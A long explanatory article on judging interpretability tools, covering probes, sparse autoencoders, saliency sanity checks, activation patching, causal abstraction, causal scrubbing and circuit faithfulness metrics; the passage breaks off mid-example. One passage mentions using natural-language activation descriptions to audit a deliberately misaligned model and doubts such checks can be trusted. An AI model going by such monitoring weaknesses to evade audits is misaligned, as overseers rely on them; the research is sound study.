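# How to judge interpretability tools: causal tests and practical usefulness

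## What does it mean for an interpretability tool to work?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. It is needed because developers write the procedure by which a neural network learns, but nobody chooses what the network ends up computing. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs fit the data. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. An interpretability tool is any method that uses or explains a model's internal workings in order to account for, monitor or change the model's behaviour. Researchers judge these tools by two standards, which do not always agree: whether the tool's explanation identifies real causes of the model's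 behaviour, and whether the tool helps somebody do a job better than a simpler method would.

### The main tools

Most of these tools start with activations, the internal numbers a model computes while processing an input. In a language model, each layer produces a long list of numbers (a vector) for each token (roughly a word), and nobody can interpret such a list by reading it directly.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one concept in a model's activations. To find out whether a layer encodes grammatical tense, for example, a researcher collects its activations on past-tense and present-tense sentences and trains the classifier to tell them apart. The probe can then score any new activation. High accuracy is evidence that the information is present, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues, who place the peak of probing between 2016 and 2019, urge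 care in drawing conclusions from presence alone.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from activations to change a model's behaviour. One way to get such a direction is to subtract one activation from another that differs from it in a single respect. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this with a couplet that Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the company Anthropic, would otherwise end on the word "rabbit". They computed one activation from a description full of rabbits and another from the same description rewritten about a mouse, took the difference Δ, and changed the model's activation h at the line break to

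h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the push. The steering worked about half the time. The output here is changed behaviour, and the claim that usually goes with it is that the direction carries the concept.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features. Its encoder turns an activation into a very long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder multiplies each strength by a fixed direction and adds up the results. The list is long because models seem to represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions. For each input, the user gets a short list of active features. A person or a language model later names each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and writing down what they have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders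 Identify Without Explaining* that training rewards only the reconstruction, and unreadable features would satisfy that goal just as well. The reconstruction also loses a good deal of information. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4 in which researchers replaced activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million features. The model's predictions became only as good as those of a model with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

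Circuit analysis produces a diagram of a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that the analyst claims carries out a particular behaviour. Šekrst and Geld describe how Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The diagram showed a feature for "Texas" becoming active before the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". The features belonged to a substitute network, built to imitate the original with more readable parts, so the diagram's accuracy about the original depends on how well the substitute imitates it.

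The newest tools describe activations in words. An activation oracle, the subject of *Activation Oracles* (2025), is a language model that takes in another model's activations together with a question about them and returns an answer in ordinary English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, needs no question. One copy of the model turns an activation h into a short description, a second copy turns the description back into an activation ĥ, and training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

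FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation, so that always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect recovery scores 1. Their NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in this objective requires the description to be true, or even legible. The English stays readable because the researchers first train both copies on summaries of text and then penalise drift from that starting point. The descriptions also confabulate: given a passage about a historical dynasty, an NLA may name a king whom the passage never mentions.

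### Plausible, faithful, useful

In an invented example, a bank uses a model to accept or refuse loan applications. A tool overlays a heat map on each form, colouring the fields (income, debts, postcode, date, form number) by how much they supposedly affected the decision. The bank doesn't know that the model's output depends almost entirely on the postcode. A loan officer looks at the coloured forms and has to pick out the decisions she should overrule.

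Suppose the tool colours income and debts on every form. The officer finds this sensible, since she would look there herself. But the map is wrong about the model, because changing the income leaves the decision the same, while changing the postcode reverses it. The map doesn't help her either, because good and bad decisions have the same colours. Suppose a second tool colours the postcode every time. Its map is accurate, but she finds it bizarre, and it still doesn't help her decide which refusals to overturn. The same map would be extremely useful to a regulator looking for discrimination, so a tool's usefulness depends on the task. Finally, suppose a third tool colours the form number when an application is unlike the bank's past ones, and the date otherwise. Neither field affects the decision, and nobody would mistake the colours for reasons. Yet if the model errs mostly on unusual applications,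 an officer who learns to distrust decisions with a coloured form number will catch more errors than she did without the tool.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. The paper uses a hypothetical system to separate faithfulness from usefulness. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users trust the explanations that look better, so they do better at their task, even though every explanation is unfaithful by design. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better user performance is not evidence of faithfulness.

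They also argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Inspection measures only plausibility. Confusing the two can do harm, as when a judge believes a convincing but false account of how a model predicted reoffending. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem, since an explanation can be convincing whether or not the prediction was correct.

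Faithfulness comes in degrees. Every explanation simplifies, so it will differ from the model on some input, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, instead of declaring it faithful or not.

### Why plausibility failed as a standard

For some years, much of the field nevertheless judged interpretability tools by plausibility. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that evaluation rested largely on "you'll know it when you see it". A year later, an experiment on image classifiers showed how badly this approach could fail.

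Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the score for a class changes as each pixel changes. For a model with two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so different weights give a different explanation. Other methods modify the gradient to get cleaner pictures. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps from these methods depended on the model at all.

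They tested this in two ways. In the first test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, block by block from the output end, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A method that explains what a model has learned should give very different maps in both tests. If an explanation of a medical scan stays the same when the model is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

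Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, failed, as did its relative Guided GradCAM. Their maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers randomised. With integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, a viewer could still make out the bird in the test photograph after many blocks had been randomised, because multiplying by the input puts the picture back into the map regardless of the gradient. But the signs of the values, which separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, had lost nearly all relation to those in the original map.

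Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model and no training data. Its output closely resembled several of the saliency maps. Edges tend to fall on the object in the photograph, so a map of them seems to confirm a viewer's expectation that the classifier relies on the object. The test showed that a convincing picture is not evidence about the model. Passing it is only a minimum requirement, though, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

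Researchers have since applied the same kind of test to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to identify which marked words really activated the feature. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, while a control that fed the network noise scored near chance. The random networks' features mostly responded to one word or a handful of words, and a label can describe such a feature accurately without capturing anything the model has learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised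 parts of the SAE instead of the model. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour through its features. The second result is more troubling because that test measures more than whether the features look interpretable.

The underlying problem is that researchers often evaluate by intuition. A researcher looks at the inputs that most activate a neuron, sees dogs in all of them, names it a dog neuron and stops. Sharkey and colleagues insist that all such descriptions are hypotheses, but the researcher has treated this one as a conclusion. Checking that the neuron responds to new pictures of dogs would add a little evidence. Ablating the neuron (removing its contribution) and finding that the model can no longer recognise dogs but does everything else as before would add much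 more. Relying on intuition also favours tools that find simple mechanisms, because people recognise those more easily than strange ones. Cherry-picking makes the problem worse, because hand-chosen examples show a tool at its best, while its users need to know how it performs on average or at its worst. Quantitative scores are not enough by themselves, because some only restate the tool's own training objective. The fraction of variance explained does this for an NLA, so it doesn't show whether the explanations are true or useful.

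### Who takes part in the test

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed to replace intuition with three levels of evaluation. The most demanding is application-grounded evaluation, in which experts do their real work with the tool. For example, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the experimenter counts the errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider explanations written by other people an important baseline for the tool to beat. Human-grounded evaluation uses laypeople and simplified tasks. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or work out how the input would have to change to change the output. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. It scores a formal property that stands in for quality, such as how few features an explanation contains, and it makes sense mainly where earlier experiments with people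 have shown that the property matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the test should match the claim, so a researcher who says a tool helps doctors should test it with doctors or on something close to their work.

These levels sort tests by their participants and tasks, not by what they measure. Asking laypeople to pick the better explanation still measures plausibility, even with many participants. The randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues used no participants, yet they provided direct evidence about faithfulness. Even a trial with experts may show that an outcome improved without showing why, as Speith and Langer (2023) observe in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. For example, an explanation can increase trust in a system by seeming to offer a justification, without improving anyone's understanding.

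Explainability papers report testing faithfulness more often than usefulness. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 such papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% included a study with users. These figures are rough (a manual check of 25 answers agreed with the model 88% of the time), and they don't measure the quality of the tests. *Position* also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainability methods. About three quarters had found them at least moderately helpful, yet 44% said a main difficulty was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality. Evidently many people find these tools helpful without being able to tell whether the explanations are true, although the sample is small and probably overrepresents satisfied users.

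Natural language autoencoders are the clearest current example of the conflict between truth and usefulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions these tools produce help automated auditors find out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, but also that the descriptions contain false statements. Šekrst and Geld reply that a sentence can carry enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what the activation does, and that a safety check should not rest on such a sentence. Moshkovitz and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that an explanation may be correct but too coarse to be informative. Researchers disagree about whether it is worse for an explanation to be false or uninformative, and about whether a tool that keeps proving useful needs a true explanation behind it.

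## How do causal tests check an explanation?

To find out whether a model uses an activation, a researcher has to change it and look at the output, because a probe can read a concept that the model never uses. Suppose a toy network has two internal numbers, h₁ and h₂, and its output is h₁. If h₂ equals 1 for past-tense sentences and 0 for present-tense ones, a probe will detect tense with perfect accuracy, yet changing h₂ leaves the output unchanged. The same problem occurs in real models. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, consider a layer whose activations accurately predict whether a language model will refuse a request. The layer may not cause the refusal, because an earlier layer may encode another concept, such as whether the request mentions weapons, that affects both the activations and the refusal. They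 also point to accurate probes whose directions don't reliably change behaviour when used as steering vectors.

### Ablation

The hard part of ablating a component is choosing what to replace its output with while the rest of the model runs as usual. Suppose a component outputs 11 when the next verb should be plural and 9 when it should be singular. Both cases are equally common, and later layers subtract 10 and use the sign of the result.

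Zero ablation replaces the output with 0. The later layers then compute −10, a signal for the singular ten times as strong as any real sentence produces, and this strange value may affect the model's behaviour more than the missing information does. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, 10, so the later layers get no signal in either direction. This is better, although the component never produces 10 either. Resampling ablation copies in the output from another sentence, chosen at random, so the later layers get an ordinary 9 or 11 that is unrelated to the current sentence.

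*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a post by Chan and colleagues at the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, makes the case for resampling. Researchers who say a component doesn't matter usually mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task, while later layers may still depend on the activations' typical size and spread. They rarely mean that the model ignores the activations entirely, in which case replacing them with enormous numbers would have no effect. Resampling preserves the size and spread and breaks only the connection with the input. Zero ablation has the advantage of needing no second input. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score other models' answers), offers zero ablation for cases where no suitable pair of inputs exists, with a warning that it pushes activations outside their normal range.

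### Activation patching

Activation patching is more selective, because the researcher chooses the input that supplies the replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model processes the landmark, a researcher runs it on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. She then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation replaced by the saved one, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each component shows where the landmark matters. It doesn't reveal components that respond only to the prompt's language, since both prompts are in English. To find those, she would patch from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt.

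Researchers call the prompt that produces the behaviour "clean" and the altered one "corrupted", and they can copy activations between the two runs in either direction. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run (noising) tests whether the original activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour.

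Either experiment needs a score. A common choice is the logit difference. A logit is the raw number a model assigns to each possible next token before it converts these numbers into probabilities, and the logit difference is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. The share of the effect restored is then

R = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose the clean run scores 4, the corrupted run scores −2, and restoring one activation raises the corrupted run's score to 1. Then R = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6, so restoring that activation recovers half the effect. Barez and colleagues warn that R can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, because a patched run can score above the clean run or below the corrupted one. If the two prompts have nearly equal scores, the denominator is close to zero and R can become very large.

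The choice of score can change how important a component appears. If a model is choosing between only two answers, raising the logit difference from −2 to 0 increases the right answer's probability from 12% to 50%, while raising it from 4 to 6 increases the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most for this sort of reason, but it has a weakness. A patch that merely damages the model and leaves it undecided between the answers would move the score in the example from −2 to 0. R would then be one third, wrongly suggesting that the patch had restored a third of the effect. They therefore advise also checking each answer's logit separately.

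### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

Patching components one at a time helps to find a circuit. To test it, researchers ablate many components at once. Barez and colleagues define two scores for a set of components S:

Necessity(S) = 1 − (score with S ablated) / (score of the intact model)

Sufficiency(S) = (score with everything outside S ablated) / (score of the intact model)

A necessity of 1 means that the behaviour disappears without S, and a sufficiency of 1 means that S alone produces all of it. Circuit faithfulness usually means how closely the isolated circuit matches the full model, which is the comparison behind sufficiency. One measure is the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where F(M) is the model's average score and F(C) is the circuit's. Some researchers call a circuit faithful only if it is also necessary.

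Neither score means much without a comparison. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating both tests on random sets of components of the same size, since ablating any large part of a model may ruin its performance. They also propose a specificity score, which divides the effect of ablating S on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. If ablation lowers performance by 3 points on the target and 1 point on each of three controls, specificity is 3/6, meaning half of the damage is to the controls.

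When components are redundant, each can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary. Suppose components A and B can each produce a behaviour independently, and the model scores 4 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does. Ablating A leaves the score at 4, so A's necessity is 1 − 4/4 = 0. Ablating everything except A also gives 4, so A's sufficiency is 4/4 = 1. The same holds for B. A researcher who ablated them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Ablating both brings the score to 0, so the pair has a necessity of 1. If the behaviour needed A and B together, each would have a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.

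The direction of patching affects which components a test misses. Corrupting one component in a clean run misses redundant components, because a backup still works, while restoring one component in a corrupted run misses components that work only in combination. Heimersheim and Nanda show that an activation can be enough to restore an answer even when the component that produces it is not enough on its own. In their invented circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head (a component that moves information from one token's position to another) copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words into the answer. Restoring only the neuron's clean activation brings back "Prize", because that activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". If the researcher ablated the head and everything else except the neuron,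 the neuron would have nothing to combine.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known use of these tests is a study of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested the model on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Across more than 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

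A model could solve the task by finding all the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues looked for this procedure among the model's attention heads, working backwards from the output. They used path patching, a form of activation patching in which the altered activation reaches only a chosen destination. They first found a few heads, which they named Name Movers, that attend to the indirect object and copy it to the output. Patching the paths into the Name Movers revealed S-Inhibition Heads, which turn the Name Movers' attention away from the subject. They then patched the paths into the S-Inhibition Heads and found heads that detect the repeated name.

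The researchers used sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names as corrupted inputs. They also ablated heads by replacing their outputs with averages over these sentences. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which is part of what the circuit has to compute.

The finished circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues give its size as 1.1% because they count each head separately at each token position. When they ablated the heads outside the circuit, the average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. The 26 heads achieve this together with all of the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that process each token position separately, which the researchers left intact. When they removed every MLP after the first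 layer, the model could no longer do the task.

Wang and colleagues encountered the redundancy problem when they removed all the Name Movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called Backup Name Movers, took over the copying. The formula above therefore gives the heads that normally write the answer a necessity of about 0.05. Heimersheim and Nanda note that compensation is usually partial. They cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of a lost component's effect, which would leave enough of the effect for ablation to detect.

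Since a faithful circuit can omit parts that the model uses, Wang and colleagues added a test of completeness. They removed the same set of heads, K, from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the results. The incompleteness score

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small whichever heads K contains. It was small when they chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. But when they built K head by head to make the score as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference. The circuit and the model can therefore respond very differently to the same damage.

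A cruder circuit shows that a faithful explanation can still be incomplete. It left out the backup heads and the Negative Name Movers, which are heads that lower the score of the right answer. Its average score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. It would count as the better explanation on faithfulness alone, but removing random sets of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

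Wang and colleagues say they could not explain how the S-Inhibition Heads come to attend where they do, or what the MLPs and layer norms (steps that rescale activations) contribute. But they used the circuit to predict a mistake. The model relies on detecting a repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated the indirect object as well. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence and 0.4% when the added sentence repeated the subject instead. They concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit. Researchers still use the task as a test bed, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

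### Causal abstraction

A high faithfulness score shows that a set of components produces most of the model's behavior on a task. It doesn't test the description of how they produce it, because the 26 heads would reach 87% whether or not they worked by finding and discarding names. Causal abstraction tests the description. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables and an alignment that assigns each variable to a place in the network. She then carries out interchange interventions, which are activation patches made in the algorithm and the network at the same time. She runs both on a base input, but replaces one variable in the algorithm with its value on a source input, and replaces the aligned activations in the network with their values on that same source input. If the network implements the algorithm in that place, both should give the same output.

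Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a small network that computes "p and q". Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and its internal values are

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°.

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. A natural hypothesis is that h₁ stores p and h₂ stores q. In a test of this hypothesis, p is false and q is true in the base input, and both are true in the source input. Replacing p with its source value gives the algorithm "true and true", so it outputs "true". In the network, h₁ takes its source value, 0.60, while h₂ keeps its base value, 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false". This one mismatch refutes the hypothesis, even though the network gives the right answer on all four possible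 ordinary inputs.

But it doesn't refute the algorithm, because the network stores p and q separately, in directions at an angle of 20° to its neurons. If the researcher rotates the activations back by 20°, swaps the value for p, and undoes the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the network answers "true". Every other swap also matches the algorithm's prediction. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, finds such rotations automatically. It trains the alignment until swaps in the rotated activations have the effects that the algorithm predicts. The network and the algorithm stay fixed during this training, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes.

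Large networks rarely match an algorithm on every swap, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps on which network and algorithm agree) / (all swaps tested).

In the example there are 16 combinations of base and source for swapping p. With the wrong alignment, only the combination above fails, so a false hypothesis scores 15/16, or 94%. A network that always answered "false" would score 75%. The score also depends on which swaps the researcher includes, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory does not specify them. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that if base and source are always the same input, the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy and does not test the network's internals.

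Geiger and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on two tasks. In one, a network received two pairs of items and had to decide whether both pairs matched or neither did. The search found internal variables for whether each pair matched. In the other, a language model judged whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word, and the search found a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". Closer analysis showed that this variable consisted of separate representations of the two words, whereas the variables in the first task could not be broken down into representations of individual items. The accuracy scores had not revealed this difference. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the approach to Alpaca, a larger language model.

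Under the strict definition, a single failed swap refutes the combination of an algorithm and an alignment. The algorithm alone is much harder to refute. Low accuracy after a thorough search for an alignment is evidence against the algorithm, but the search may have missed the right rotation.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a procedure from Redwood Research, tests the same kind of hypothesis by making changes that should have no effect if the hypothesis is right. If a component only passes on one piece of information, any other activation carrying the same information should work equally well in its place. The procedure makes all the replacements the hypothesis permits, throughout the network, in the same run.

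In their example, a model receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A computes whether the first number exceeds 3, component B computes whether the second does, and component D combines the two results to determine whether at least one does. The hypothesis treats the third number and component C as irrelevant. To compute D for the input (5, 6, 7), the procedure picks a random input whose first number also exceeds 3, such as (8, 0, 4), and uses it to get A's activation. For B it picks another random input whose second number exceeds 3, and for C it picks any input. It then applies the same rule to A's own inputs. Only the first number should affect A, so the procedure keeps the 8 and takes the other two numbers from yet another random input.

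If the hypothesis is right, the scrubbed model should perform as well as the original. Redwood Research measure this by the loss, a number that is higher the worse the model's predictions are:

share recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − original loss),

where the random loss is what the model gets when the correct answers are in shuffled order. They tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses balances. Their hypothesis was that two attention heads check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. With details about how the pair of heads gets its information, the hypothesis recovered 88% of performance. With details about the third head instead, it recovered 84%, and with both sets of details 72%. By then, a single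 run could combine activations from 51 different inputs.

The score fell because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements and so has more chances to fail. A hypothesis that everything in the model matters would permit no replacements, so it would score 100% while explaining nothing. Scores are therefore comparable only between hypotheses that are about equally specific.

The test can also improve an explanation. Redwood Research examined induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, they predict B. A simple account, in which the head matches a single earlier token, recovered only 35%. When the researchers expanded the account to let the head compare three consecutive tokens and added several other routes for information, it recovered 86%.

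A clear drop in performance counts against a hypothesis because it means scrubbing discarded some information that mattered. But some errors cannot cause a drop. If two features always occur together in the data, a hypothesis that mistakes one for the other permits exactly the same replacements as the correct one, so scrubbing cannot distinguish them.

Causal scrubbing also has no pass mark. The procedure accepts a replacement only if the relevant values are exactly equal, yet Redwood Research were willing to accept hypotheses that lost some performance, and acknowledged the inconsistency. A few months after publication, one of the post's authors commented that they no longer knew how to interpret the percentages. A score of 50% might mean that an explanation was basically wrong, or that it was mostly right but missing some minor factors. In another comment, an author called the group's causal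 scrubbing results for the indirect-object circuit mediocre, and said the group had abandoned interpretability research because of negative results from the method.

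## How can a test of an explanation give the wrong verdict?

The indirect-object circuit scored 87% in a test that replaced the outputs of GPT-2 small's other attention heads with averages. If Wang and colleagues had removed those heads in another way, the score would have been different, and they might have chosen a different circuit.

### The score depends on the ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the procedures of seven circuit studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in what they removed (a component's whole output or a single connection between two components), what they put in its place, and whether they did this at every token position.

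They then retested the indirect-object circuit. Its score rose when they removed connections instead of whole outputs, and fell when they used resampling instead of averages or ignored the token positions that the circuit specifies. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so the most direct test of their claim removes every other connection and takes the positions into account. The median score in that test was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

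The score also depends on whether the researcher averages before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 1 on one sentence and 5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 on both. Both averages are 3, so averaging first gives the circuit a score of 100%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 300% and 60%, which average 180%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores with the other order, and found that percentages for single sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands. A circuit with an average score of 87% can therefore overshoot the full model on some sentences and undershoot it on others.

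Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer whose mechanism they knew, because a program called Tracr had compiled it from written code. At each position in a string, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every string, so resampling replaces this information with an identical copy and makes the connection seem unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys the information and makes the connection seem essential. Earlier researchers had used the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer when grading three automatic search methods based on resampling, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the resampling circuit instead, all three were perfect.

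They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once the researcher has also chosen an ablation. That choice partly determines what counts as part of the task. A circuit tested with zero ablation must include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation leaves that machinery running and tests only the choice between names.

### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

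These differences would matter less if every ablation ranked circuits in the same order. An invented example shows why they need not. A model decides whether the next verb is plural by adding up the outputs of three components and answering "plural" if the total exceeds 10. The first component, a reliable cue, outputs 1 for plural and −1 for singular. The second, a weak cue, outputs 0.5 or −0.5 and is right 80% of the time. The third outputs 10 on every sentence. Plural and singular are equally common, and the intact model always follows the reliable cue. Two circuits of equal size then agree with the model this often:

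| Circuit | Rest of the model resampled | Rest of the model set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable cue and weak cue | 100% | 50% |
| Weak cue and constant | 50% | 80% |

The first circuit still receives the constant 10 under resampling, because every sentence supplies it. Under zero ablation, its total never exceeds 1.5, so it always answers "singular". The second circuit follows the weak cue under zero ablation, but under resampling, the reliable cue's output from a random sentence overrides it.

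Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this effect context distortion: replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it. To find out how often it leads researchers to the wrong circuit, they compared circuits in pairs of equal size. On 100 prompts they computed a faithfulness score, F, which is higher the closer the circuit's output probabilities are to the intact model's. On another 100 prompts they measured Q, the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the intact model. They call the circuit with the higher Q the better one. The score misranks a pair when

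Q(better) > Q(worse), but F(worse) > F(better).

They first generated circuits without a search method, by swapping randomly chosen parts of a known circuit for the same number of parts from outside it. In one task, Greater-Than, GPT-2 small must complete a range of years with a year later than the first. Here Q counts valid years instead of agreement with the model. Under resampling, F misranked 4.4% of the pairs of edited circuits. Under zero ablation, it misranked 53.4% of the same pairs, and the higher-scoring circuit's rate of valid answers was on average 25.5 percentage points lower than the other circuit's. Mean ablation did worse than zero ablation when they compared the published indirect-object circuit with edited versions, misranking 33.9% of the pairs compared with 3.9%.

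They then compared circuits that automatic search methods had found. On four language-model tasks, with resampling, F misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method. Other scores did little better. Pooled across methods, F misranked 18.0% of the pairs, the logit difference 16.4% and a difference in probabilities 17.6%.

However, measuring Q also requires an ablation, and Geng and colleagues chose resampling. A "better" circuit is therefore one that reproduces the model's answers when everything outside it carries signals from other prompts. In the invented example, a researcher who measured Q with zero ablation would have called the second circuit better and concluded that resampling misranks the pair. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% shows that zero ablation and resampling give different results for Greater-Than circuits, but not which method's results are closer to the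 mechanism. Similarly, the published circuit for completing Python documentation agreed with its model on only 34% of answers, and Q can't distinguish whether the circuit is missing something important or resampling disrupts it.

This objection doesn't apply to the misrankings under resampling, where F and Q use the same ablation, but those misrankings have another possible cause. F compares probabilities, while Q compares only the final answers. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 51% to the right name and 49% to the wrong one. A circuit that assigns them 49% and 51% matches the model almost perfectly by F but gives the wrong answer. A circuit that assigns them 99% and 1% gives the right answer but has a much lower F. The loss from most of these misrankings was also small. Among the automatically discovered circuits, the average loss was below two percentage points for every method.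 Among the edited ones, the loss was five points or more in 333 of 2,879 misranked pairs.

The best evidence for context distortion comes from reversing it. Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error persisted on new prompts and made a difference of at least half a point. Without changing the circuits, they restored some of the intact model's signals outside them. In 96 pairs, they found a set of signals whose restoration gave the better circuit the higher score on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough. Restoration worked in 49 of the 50 pairs that resampling had misranked, so activations from real prompts can also distort a circuit's surroundings. If they distort F, they presumably distort Q as well. Restoration is not a better way to score circuits, because the researchers tried up to 50 sets of signals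 per pair and already knew which circuit should score higher. They also note that the restored signals may carry information that the circuit could not compute by itself.

### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

A patch to a single direction in a component's activations can fail in another way: it can change the output exactly as the researcher predicted, but by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that takes a number x, computes three internal values

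h = (x, 0, x),

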